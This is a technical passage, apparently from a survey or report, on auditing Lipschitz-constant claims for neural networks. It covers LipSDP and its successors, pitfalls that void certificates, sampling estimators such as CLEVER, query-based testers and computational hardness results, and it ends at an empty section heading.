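The faulty version accepts any positive bound, however small, for a network with two tanh neurons described by Pauli and colleagues. That network closely follows a cosine curve and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The faulty version also fails for f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). If the multiplier for the pair of neurons is 1 and the others are 0, T has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then TW₁ is zero because both neurons have the same incoming weight, and 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ equals T, which has no negative eigenvalue. The condition therefore holds for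 every positive ρ, and the program can certify a bound of 0.001 even though the function has slope 1 between 0 and 1.

An auditor who receives a LipSDP certificate should therefore confirm that T is diagonal. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues later also used pair multipliers in some of the experiments in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and say that, in general, only the version without pair multipliers certifies the Lipschitz constant.

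Pauli and colleagues prove the corrected theorem and use it in training. They alternate between reducing the loss and moving the weights to satisfy the LipSDP condition for a chosen L. Even when the developer has enforced L correctly, the network's product bound can be well above L, so the auditor may need LipSDP to confirm the claim. The multipliers stay fixed during training, and an auditor who optimises them afterwards will get a bound no higher than L, apart from numerical error.

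This training method keeps two copies of the weights, one that minimises the loss and one that satisfies the constraint. The copies should agree when training has converged. The guarantee applies only to the second, so a developer who releases the first before they agree may release a network that violates the bound L.

### Faster successors

LipSDP becomes slow because its matrix grows with the total number of neurons. Most of the matrix's entries are zero, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Xue and colleagues use this pattern to replace the single large condition with many smaller ones. They prove that the resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, gives exactly the same bound. On random networks with up to 50 layers and 50 neurons per layer, it was much faster than LipSDP when the network had more than about 20 layers. The product bound took less than a tenth of a second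 on every network.

GLipSDP (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024, *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*) also works layer by layer and extends the approach to convolutions, pooling and residual connections. For fully connected networks, it gives the same bound as LipSDP. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, GLipSDP can use matrices that don't grow with the size of the image. The original LipSDP has to treat each position as a separate neuron. It ran out of memory on every convolutional network tested except the smallest, which had two layers of eight channels on a 14 × 14 grid, or about 3,100 neurons.

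This saving reduces accuracy somewhat. GLipSDP treats an image as part of an infinite plane, without accounting for edge effects. It also restricts the form of the matrices that link one layer to the next.

GLipSDP gave a bound of 13.6 for an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.0, and running the network on inputs showed that its Lipschitz constant was at least 13.3. If the developer had declared a bound of 15, a verifier could have confirmed it with GLipSDP but not with the product bound.

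GLipSDP ran out of memory on a 32 GB laptop when applied to a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Splitting the network into pieces gave an upper bound of 1,273 after about seven and a half hours, compared with 2,057 for the product bound. LipLT, which needs no semidefinite program, gave a tighter bound of 787. Running the network had only established a lower bound of 31, so a declared bound between 31 and 787 could be neither confirmed nor ruled out.

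ECLipsE-Fast, a method from 2024, avoids solvers by using a formula to choose the multipliers, one layer at a time. For each layer, it computes a matrix M such that the change q in that layer's outputs satisfies

qᵀMq ≤ ‖d‖²,

where d is still the change in the network's input. This confines q to an ellipsoid, whereas the product bound only confines it to a ball. In the example network, the ellipsoid for an input change of length 1 has a half-axis of √2 along (1, 1) but only 1 along (1, −1). The second weight matrix responds only to movement along (1, −1), which it stretches by √2, so the bound is √2, or about 1.41. This lies between LipSDP's 1 and the product bound's 2.

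Syed and Hu show that the formula can include a constant c between 0 and 2, and that ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1. For the example network, the bound becomes √(2/c), so c = 1.9 gives 1.03. Every permitted value of c gives a valid bound, so the auditor can try many values and keep the lowest bound.

They also derive three other formulas, two of which use sums of absolute entries instead of spectral norms. On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, the best of the new formulas lowered the bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. No single formula or value of c was best for every network. Setting c to 1.3 lowered the bound on the MNIST networks but raised it on the deep random ones.

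### Local bounds and exact methods

LipSDP and the faster bounds above ignore the biases, so they allow combinations of active neurons that may not occur for any input. If the developer declared the bound only for a limited region of inputs, the auditor can use the biases and the region to rule out some of these combinations.

Bound propagation starts with a range for each network input and calculates, layer by layer, a range for the input to each neuron. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative has slope 0, and one whose input is always positive has slope 1. If the range includes both signs, the slope could be anything from 0 to 1. The auditor then bounds the Jacobian over all possible slopes.

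For inputs from 2 to 3, both neurons of f are always active, so the local bound is 1 − 1 = 0. For inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, the second neuron is always inactive and the first may be active or inactive, so the bound is 1. LipSDP can use the same information if the auditor gives it the narrower slope ranges.

The ranges tend to widen with every layer because the calculation treats them as independent of each other. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −1 to 1. Dividing a region into smaller pieces reduces this error, so it can help when the region's bound is too high. The Lipschitz constant on a convex region is at most the largest bound among the pieces that cover it, because the straight line between any two inputs in the region passes through the pieces one after another.

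With both biases set to 0, f has a true Lipschitz constant of 0, but bound propagation on the region from −1 to 1 gives 1 because each neuron could be active or inactive there. If the auditor splits the region at 0, the overall bound drops to 0. Both neurons are inactive on the left and active on the right, so the bound is 0 on each side.

Branch and bound repeats such splits. It keeps a list of pieces with an upper bound for each, divides the piece with the highest bound, and discards any piece whose bound is below the steepest slope already found. If it runs to the end, it gives the exact constant. An auditor can also stop early, because the highest bound still on the list is a valid U.

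Splitting the input range works only when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would produce about 10⁹²⁵ pieces. Exact methods therefore usually split on whether particular neurons are active. A mixed-integer program does this by giving each neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1 and using linear constraints to link that variable to the neuron's input. Xue and colleagues cite a method of this kind that computes the Lipschitz constant exactly in the maximum norm and in the norm that sums absolute entries. Linear constraints can describe both of these norms but not the Euclidean norm.

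In the worst case, the number of combinations still doubles with each added neuron, reaching about a billion for 30 neurons. An exact method may finish much sooner if most neurons are always on or always off within the declared region, so it is most promising for small controllers and narrow domains.

### What can void a certificate

A program based on a theorem about upper bounds may not return an upper bound. The most common danger is power iteration, which can underestimate spectral norms, as it can in training. Scaman and Virmaux use automatic differentiation to run it on any linear layer, including convolutions. If the program underestimates each of 50 layers by 1%, it returns 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, times the true product, and an auditor could accept a false claim.

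For an ordinary weight matrix, the auditor can compute all the singular values with a standard routine, take the largest, and add a small allowance for rounding. Another option is Gram iteration, which Syed and Hu mention as a method for convolutional layers and which approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares the singular values and makes the largest one more dominant. The auditor repeats this step, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes the root that undoes the repeated squaring.

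For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the Frobenius norm is 1.345. After one to four steps, the estimates are 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Each is a valid upper bound, so the auditor can stop at any point.

Convolutions create a second difficulty, because the matrix of the full linear map is often too large to store. A layer that maps 64 channels of 32 × 32 numbers to 64 channels of the same size has a matrix with about 4.3 billion entries. Some training code uses the norm of the reshaped filters instead, which can give a bound that is much too low. For example, a 3 × 3 filter that averages nine neighbouring pixels has nine weights of 1/9, which reshape into a single row with a norm of 1/3. But the norm of the full map is close to 1 for a large image, because the filter leaves a uniform image unchanged except at the edges.

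The spectral norm of any matrix is at most the square root of the product of its largest row sum and largest column sum, both taken over absolute values. For this filter, both sums are at most 1, so the norm is at most 1. The auditor can calculate both sums from the filter weights without building the matrix.

A proven bound also needs correct constants for the other layers. Scaman and Virmaux give max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image, a constant of 1. That is correct only if the windows don't overlap, and Pauli and colleagues (2024) note that AlexNet's do. With windows three pixels wide placed two pixels apart, one pixel can belong to four windows. Raising that pixel's value can raise four outputs equally, so the constant is √4 = 2. AlexNet has three such layers, so if the calculation used 1 for each, the figure of 36 million would have to be multiplied by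 eight to give a proven bound.

Overestimating an activation's Lipschitz constant keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Scaman and Virmaux use a constant of 1 for sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/4, so a bound that uses 1 is too large by a factor of four for each sigmoid layer. Assuming slopes between 0 and 1 would be unsound for GELU, an activation common in language models, because its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13.

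During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. The finished network normally uses stored values instead, so batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, g/√(v + ε), where g is a trained weight, v is the stored variance and ε is a small constant. If g is 1 and v + ε is 0.0001, the factor is 100, which a calculation that covers only the weight matrices would miss.

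Combining this scaling with the neighbouring weight matrix before computing the norm can give a tighter bound than multiplying the two norms. Suppose a layer has a diagonal weight matrix with entries 0.01 and 1, and the normalisation multiplies the two channels by 100 and 1. The weight matrix has norm 1 and the scaling has norm 100, so multiplying them gives a bound of 100. The combined layer leaves its input unchanged, so its norm is 1.

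Semidefinite solvers work to a finite accuracy, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments of Xue and colleagues, so the matrix they return may have a slightly negative eigenvalue, which the theorem does not allow. The auditor can increase the solver's multipliers and ρ a little, then check the resulting matrix in exact arithmetic. For the example network, multipliers of 1.001 and ρ = 1.002 make every eigenvalue strictly positive and raise the bound only from 1 to 1.001.

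A similar allowance may be necessary when a developer has trained every layer to have a norm of exactly 1. The computed product might be 1.0000003, and a strict comparison with L = 1 would leave a correct claim undecided. The parties need to agree on a tolerance.

Rounding in the network itself is a different problem, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic. The function x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If x is 2⁻²⁴, the sum falls halfway between these two and rounds down to 1. If x is the next larger 32-bit number, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ higher, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output therefore changes by 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) times as much as the input.

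Taken literally, a Lipschitz claim about the program that runs on a computer is almost always false because of rounding. The developer can instead make the claim about the network in exact arithmetic, or allow for a rounding error of up to e in each output, in which case the outputs for inputs u and v can differ by at most L · ‖u − v‖ + 2e.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, changes them much more than ordinary rounding does. For a 512 × 512 matrix with norm 1 and weights between −0.1 and 0.1, 8-bit storage can change each weight by up to 0.0004. In the worst case, where all the changes reinforce one another, this adds 0.2 to the norm, although random rounding errors would typically add no more than about 0.01. If ten such layers all had the worst-case error, the product bound would rise from 1 to about 6.

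A certificate for the original weights therefore doesn't cover the quantised network. The auditor should compute U from the weights that the deployed network uses. If the network also rounds its activations to a few levels, its output jumps between those levels, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant on a continuous domain. The claim then needs an error allowance or a domain of separate points, such as 8-bit images.

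### The methods compared

The table lists the methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Soundness in the second column assumes correct layer constants and safe rounding.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound, AutoLip | Sound if each layer norm is exact or an overestimate | One norm per layer; under 0.1 seconds for 50 layers of 50 neurons | AlexNet |
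| ECLipsE-Fast and the formulas of Syed and Hu | Sound | One norm or set of sums per layer for each value of c | 100 layers of 160 neurons |
| SeqLip | Sound if the search tries every setting | About a million settings for a layer of 20 neurons | 10 layers of 20 neurons |
| Greedy SeqLip | None; may be too low | Gradient ascent for each activation layer | AlexNet |
| LipSDP with diagonal T | Sound; never above the product bound | 735 seconds for 3,000 hidden neurons | 3,000 neurons whole; 50,000 in pieces |
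| Chordal-LipSDP | Same bound as LipSDP | Faster than LipSDP on deep networks | 50 layers of 50 neurons |
| GLipSDP | Sound; same bound as LipSDP on fully connected networks | 229 seconds for the 18-layer residual network | 64 layers of 64 neurons whole; 8-layer CIFAR-10 network in pieces |
| Bound propagation | Sound within the stated region | Low for one region, but many regions may be needed | Depends on the size of the region |
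| Branch and bound, mixed-integer programming | Exact if it finishes; sound if stopped early | Can double with each neuron | About 30 neurons if it has to try every combination |

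## Measured sensitivity

An auditor who can't get U down to the declared bound L can instead try to get M above it by running the network and looking for inputs where the output changes faster than L allows.

### Pairs, Jacobians and gradient ascent

The simplest measurement uses two inputs, u and v. The auditor runs the network on both and computes

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖.

For any pair of inputs in the domain, the ratio of output change to input change is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but some pairs give tighter bounds than others. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the inputs 0.2 and 0.7 give a ratio of 1, which is the true constant. The inputs 0.5 and 3 give only 0.2, because f is flat over most of the interval between them. Nearby pairs avoid averaging the slope over a long interval, but rounding matters more as the inputs get closer. With L = 10 and a rounding error of up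 to 10⁻⁶ in each output, the allowance for rounding is 2% of the permitted output change when the inputs are 10⁻⁵ apart, and 20 times the permitted change when they are 10⁻⁸ apart.

The spectral norm of the Jacobian at a point is the largest factor by which the network amplifies very small input changes there, so it is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Automatic differentiation, which training code uses to compute gradients, can also compute the Jacobian. Power iteration can then estimate the norm, and any underestimate is still a lower bound.

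The computed Jacobian can be wrong at a kink. The function x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is zero everywhere, but common software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 1 for this function at x = 0. An auditor who finds a steep Jacobian should confirm it by taking a small step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most and comparing the outputs at the two inputs. If the declared domain consists of separate points, such as 8-bit images, both inputs must be among those points.

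Gradient ascent searches for steep places by repeatedly moving an input in the direction that increases the slope. Luo and colleagues do this with Adam, a common optimiser, for networks that have second derivatives. In a plain ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, the slope is constant within each piece, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. The auditor can instead adjust u and v together to increase their ratio, which does change within a piece. Both versions can stop at a local peak, so it helps to start from many inputs.

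An auditor can refute the function claim with one pair of inputs, but no finite set of measurements can prove it on a continuous domain. Some other function has the same outputs and slopes at every tested input but exceeds the bound somewhere between them.

### A spike that sampling misses

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero except for one triangular spike. The spike is 10⁻⁶ wide, rises with slope 1000 and falls with slope −1000, so it is only 0.0005 high. The developer declares a bound of 1, which is 1000 times too small.

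The auditor computes the slope at 10,000 random points, spread uniformly over the interval. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the spike, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

In the other 99% of cases, every slope is 0, so M is 0. The auditor would need about three million points for a 95% chance of a hit. Random pairs are worse because even if one input lands exactly on the peak, the other is typically a few tenths away, so the ratio is around 0.001 or 0.002.

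More inputs can make the search harder. If the function has two inputs and the spike occupies a square with sides of 10⁻⁶, the chance that 10,000 points hit it falls from 1% to one in a hundred million. Even a wide region is hard to hit in enough dimensions. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, a region that spans 90% of the range of every number fills 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the volume. But if the spike depends on only one pixel, 10,000 points still have a 1% chance of hitting it, because it extends through the whole space as a ridge.

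An auditor with the weights is in a much better position. With w = 5 × 10⁻⁷, three hidden neurons produce a spike that starts at a:

s(x) = 1000 · ReLU(x − a) − 2000 · ReLU(x − a − w) + 1000 · ReLU(x − a − 2w).

The output weights of 1000 and −2000 are easy to spot, and the product bound is about 4,243. A deeper network could produce the same steepness with ten layers of norm 2, so that no single weight looks unusual, but the product of the norms cannot be less than the true constant of 1000. The auditor therefore won't accept the claim because of a hidden spike.

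A large product bound doesn't refute the claim either, since many harmless networks have one. Here the biases put the three kinks at a, a + w and a + 2w, which divide the interval into four straight pieces. Measuring the slope once on each piece gives the exact Lipschitz constant, whereas three million random measurements would probably, but not certainly, find it. Large networks have far too many pieces to measure each one, but the weights can still help in choosing where to start a search.

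Random sampling supports a weaker claim than the function claim, which requires a slope of at most L at every input. If 10,000 independent samples all have slopes of at most L, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that inputs with steeper slopes make up less than 0.03% of the distribution the samples came from.

### Estimating the maximum from samples

Statistical estimators try to infer the steepest slope from a sample of slopes. The best known is CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). It estimates how far an attacker must move an image to change a classifier's answer, using the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between the winning class's score and another class's.

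CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, computes the length of the lead's gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times. By a theorem about extreme values, if such maxima, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution as the samples grow, that distribution belongs to one of three families. CLEVER fits the 500 maxima with a distribution from the family that has a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull, and uses its upper end to estimate the Lipschitz constant. The image's score is the lead divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

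Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and for nearly all of their images the test did not reject it. But a good fit to the observed maxima doesn't show how steep the function is in a region that no sample reached. If the spike function had slopes between 0 and 1 everywhere outside the spike, 512,000 samples would still miss the spike 60% of the time, and whenever they missed it, the fitted upper end would be near 1.

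Attacks can show that an estimate is too low. If the lead is m and an attack changes the answer by moving the image a distance r, the lead has dropped by at least m, so the constant is at least m/r. If the CLEVER score is larger than r, the estimated constant is below m/r and therefore too low. In the Euclidean norm, this happened for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, depending on the attack's target class, and for at most 4% on two other large classifiers. In the maximum norm, it never happened for any of the three. The estimates were worse for a small fully connected CIFAR-10 network. With the runner-up class as the target, its average score was 0.599, but the average attack distance was only 0.262, so for at least some images the estimate was less than half the true constant.

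Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels. Every step is flat, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, and CLEVER treats the network as constant. A staircase with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so he replaces each jump with a ramp of slope 1/δ that takes up a fraction δ of the step. Narrower ramps make the true constant larger and a random sample less likely to land on a ramp. Ordinary floating-point rounding can have a similar effect, with no warning from CLEVER, for example when a sigmoid is so flat that the computer stores its gradient as zero.

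Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for people who can see inside the network and so can skip the staircase when computing gradients. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with a layer in front that cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without the layer and 0.102 with it, so the layer no longer made the classifier look more robust.

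This answers the objection for the robustness score if the user has found every layer that hides gradients, but it doesn't help with a Lipschitz bound. If the network behind the staircase has slope 3 and the ramps take up a fifth of each step, the whole system has slope 15, and the corrected method would still estimate about 3. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also supports Goodfellow's position, describing CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

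The estimate can also exceed the true constant, because the fit extrapolates beyond the samples. An auditor therefore can't use it as U or M. The largest gradient in the sample is a valid lower bound for the quantity measured, and the only part of the calculation that can support a rejection.

### Testing with a limited number of queries

*Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (Jha and Raskhodnikova, 2011) introduced tests that use a limited number of queries to check for the Lipschitz property in functions with finitely many possible inputs. Such a function is ε-far from Lipschitz if making it Lipschitz would require changing its value on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A tester must accept Lipschitz functions and reject ε-far ones, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for a function that breaks the bound but is not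 ε-far.

One of their testers handles d-bit inputs, where the distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ. Two inputs are never more than d apart, so the outputs of a function with bound 1 can't differ by more than d. The tester first checks this on random inputs. It then picks random pairs that differ in a single bit and rejects the function if any pair's outputs differ by more than 1. A Lipschitz function always passes. The difficult part is proving that a function far from Lipschitz has many pairs that violate the bound. Jha and Raskhodnikova do this by repairing the function one bit position at a time and tracking how the violations change.

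*Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) improved the result. For inputs of n bits, its argument implies that a random pair of inputs that differ in one bit violates the bound with probability at least about ε/n, so testing a number of pairs proportional to n/ε is enough. For n coordinates with k levels each, the number of queries is proportional to (n log k)/ε, which matches the known lower bounds.

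For 8-bit CIFAR-10 images, n is 3,072 and k is 256. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 2.5 million queries, up to a constant factor, which is very few compared with the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

But the guarantee is much weaker than the declared bound. Suppose the spike function is defined on a grid of 10⁸ inputs. The spike covers about 100 of them, so changing those values, one in a million, makes the function flat. A tester with ε = 0.01 may therefore accept the function despite its slope of 1000. Choosing ε = 10⁻⁶ would raise the number of queries to tens of millions, even in one dimension.

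For images, the larger problem is that the fraction counts every possible image equally. Nearly all of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images look like random noise, so a network could break its bound at every photograph and still be extremely close to Lipschitz in this sense. *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) lets some inputs count more than others, but only if each coordinate varies independently, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not.

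These testers also measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates, and they look at one output at a time. A single-pixel change has the same length in this norm as in the Euclidean norm, so a bad pair refutes a Euclidean bound too. A pass is weaker evidence, because a function can have a much larger constant in the Euclidean norm. For example, the sum of all 3,072 pixel values has a constant of 1 in the testers' norm and about 55.4 in the Euclidean norm.

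Strict testers may also reject a function that breaks the bound at only a few inputs. A tolerant tester must accept any function within a small distance ε of being Lipschitz. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) describes one that also rejects functions more than 2.01ε away. For inputs of d bits, the number of queries it needs grows faster than any fixed power of d, which makes it impractical for inputs as large as images.

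### Measured values on trained networks

The spike is an artificial worst case, and ordinary training may not produce anything like it. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared measured lower bounds with product bounds on networks trained without a Lipschitz constraint. The measured lower bound, M, is the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples, using Euclidean norms.

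Their clearest test is a ReLU classifier with two inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 45 training points in three classes. M, computed from the Jacobians at the training points, was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. With only two inputs, they could also cover the whole domain with a million points. The steepest slope they found was 144.2, so M was within 6% of it. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to those boundaries.

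Another comparison, between Jacobians and pairs of training examples, used a network with 256 hidden neurons and 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. Late in training, the Jacobians gave a lower bound of 19.4 on the Lipschitz constant. The best of the roughly eight million pairs gave only 8.8, because two examples are usually far apart. An auditor who tested only those pairs would have missed a violation of a declared bound of 10.

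In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above M, measured at 200,000 ImageNet photographs. A second test used ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, to check whether M missed much steeper slopes. Averaging pairs of the 1,000 photographs with the steepest slopes gave images where the slopes were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two.

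Khromov and Singh conclude that M is much closer than the product bound to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope on the data and its surroundings. The two-input network supports this well. The evidence for the large networks is weaker, because it only compares samples with other samples and would miss a steep region outside all of them. The enormous gap between M and the product bound doesn't show how good M is either, since the product bound is the loosest of the certified bounds and they didn't compute a tighter one. In the 18-layer network that GLipSDP bounded, the measured value of 13.3 was very close to the certified 13.6, so M was nearly exact in that case. None of this evidence covers a network whose developer planted a steep region where sampling would almost never find it.

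The measured slope depends on the number of samples, even on ordinary data. For ResNet-18, the steepest slope over the full ImageNet training set was about 279. Random subsets of 50,000 photographs gave 220.5 on average, which is 21% lower, and subsets of 400,000 were still 6% lower. If the developer had declared a bound of 270, an auditor with 50,000 photographs would probably have left the claim undecided, while one with the full set could have rejected it. But using the full set takes a lot of computation, because it has about 1.2 million photographs and each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. For ResNet-50, Khromov and Singh estimate that it takes almost as much computation as training the network once.

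They also tried to find steeper points by attacking the training images of six small CIFAR-10 networks. The largest slope rose in three networks, by less than 5% in each, and fell in the other three. The attack was designed to find inputs that the network would misclassify, so an auditor who searches directly for steep slopes might find steeper points.

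## Networks whose bound holds but cannot be certified

A declared bound can be true and still lie between M and U, however long the auditor keeps working. Sometimes the obstacle is computational, because no fast algorithm can decide every function claim if a widely held conjecture is right. In other cases, the upper bounds don't account for some property of the network, such as its biases or the scale of individual neurons.

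### Why no fast test settles every claim

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for it, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, would also give fast algorithms for thousands of search problems that have no known fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

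The proof uses networks of the form

f(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + ReLU(wₙ · x),

where each wₖ is a vector of weights. The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors whose neurons are active there. If none of the vectors is a combination of the others, every subset of neurons is the active set for some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can form. For w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (−2, 1), the lengths are 3 for the first alone, 2.24 for the second alone and 1.41 for both, so the constant is 3. With 60 vectors there are about 10¹⁸ subsets, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux start from an equivalent problem, maximising a quadratic function over a cube whose corners correspond to the subsets.

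The problem is to decide whether the network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number, which is exactly the function claim. A single pair of inputs can prove a false claim wrong, but a true claim may have no short proof. If every true claim had a proof that an auditor could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, and most computer scientists believe it does not. If they are right, even a developer with unlimited computing power could not always supply a short certificate.

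Even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) show that no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their result applies when inputs are measured by their largest absolute entry or by the sum of their absolute entries. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and says that a classic search problem takes exponential time.

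For networks with two hidden layers, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant to within any factor, unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows this by building a network from a graph whose vertices have k colours. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a graph contains k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. Each vertex gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The network has one input per colour, meant to be the number of a vertex of that colour. It scores one point for each input that equals a vertex's number, and one for each pair of inputs whose sum equals that of two vertices joined by an edge.

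For three colours, the full score is 3 + 3 = 6. Some input reaches it if the graph contains the group of vertices, and otherwise no input scores more than 5. Subtracting 5 and applying one more ReLU gives a network that is zero everywhere if the group doesn't exist and positive somewhere if it does. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero in the first case and positive in the second. Any factor times zero is still zero, so an algorithm that approximates the constant within any guaranteed factor would also determine whether the graph contains the group.

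If a ReLU network has very few inputs, an auditor can list all the regions on which it is linear and compute the slope in each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of regions grows at most like n^(h·d). For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this estimate is about 10⁸ regions with two inputs, which is feasible to list, and 10⁴⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the exponent in its running time has to grow in proportion to d.

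In a deep network, even a single input can be enough to make the problem hard. The function

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 30 times takes only 60 hidden neurons and produces more than a billion straight pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves hardness for such one-input networks by a reduction from MAX-2SAT, which asks how many of a list of simple logical conditions can hold at once. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%.

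The Lipschitz constant is easy to compute for some kinds of network. If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, a ReLU network with one output is a convex function of its input. Froese and colleagues show that an auditor can compute the constant of a convex network in polynomial time when inputs are measured by the sum of their entries' absolute values. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the steepest slope in each coordinate direction appears far from the origin, where the biases no longer affect it. The auditor can therefore set the biases to zero and run the network on every input that has one entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The largest output is the Lipschitz constant. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so this takes 6,144 runs.

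### What hardness means for one network

Verifying a Lipschitz bound is NP-hard in general, so if P ≠ NP, every fast sound test leaves some true claims undecided. A particular network may still be easy to verify. If its product bound is below L, the auditor can accept the claim in seconds.

NP-hardness doesn't show how to find a hard network either, but a developer could build one using cryptography. The developer could multiply two primes of about 300 digits and store only the product, N, in the network. ReLU networks can simulate logical formulas, a technique Froese and colleagues use in several proofs, so the network could test whether its input encodes a factor of N between 2 and some limit T. Its output would spike steeply at such inputs and be zero otherwise.

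If T is below both primes, the output is zero everywhere and any declared bound is true. If T is between them, the output has a spike, which makes a small declared bound false. The developer knows which case holds, but even with the weights, an auditor would have to work out whether N has a factor below T, and nobody has published a practical way to do this for numbers of that size.

### Neurons that never switch on

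Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a factoring puzzle, but simpler features can also make the bounds loose. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the looseness of the product bound to dead neurons, biases and badly scaled weights.

Their example of a dead neuron is

ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU's output is at least 0, so the outer ReLU's input is at most 0 and its output is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 1000 × 1000, or one million. LipSDP also gives one million, because it allows each neuron's slope to be anything from 0 to 1, including 1 for both neurons. Bound propagation solves this case because it establishes that the outer neuron's input is never positive, which makes that neuron's slope 0.

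Other dead neurons are harder to detect. The function t above never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(1000 · (t(x) − 1.2)) is dead on that interval. Bound propagation treats the two parts of t as independent. It gives both ReLU(2x) and 2 · ReLU(2x − 1) a range of 0 to 2, so its upper limit for t is 2, which is high enough to switch the later neuron on. The resulting Lipschitz bound is 2000. Dividing the interval into 20 equal pieces shows that the neuron is dead on each of them and lowers the bound to 0.

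When a network has thousands of inputs, the auditor can't divide the domain finely enough. Deciding whether a neuron ever switches on, a problem Froese and colleagues call positivity, is NP-hard even for a neuron in the second hidden layer.

A neuron can also be inactive on all the training data without being dead. Kuang and colleagues describe a neuron ReLU(1000h), where h is negative for every training example but can become positive on unfamiliar inputs. The neuron contributes nothing to the Jacobians at the training examples, but its slope of 1000 counts towards the global Lipschitz constant. In this case the high upper bound is a correct warning. A small declared bound might hold for inputs that resemble the training data, but the developer would have to define that domain.

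### Biases that keep slopes apart

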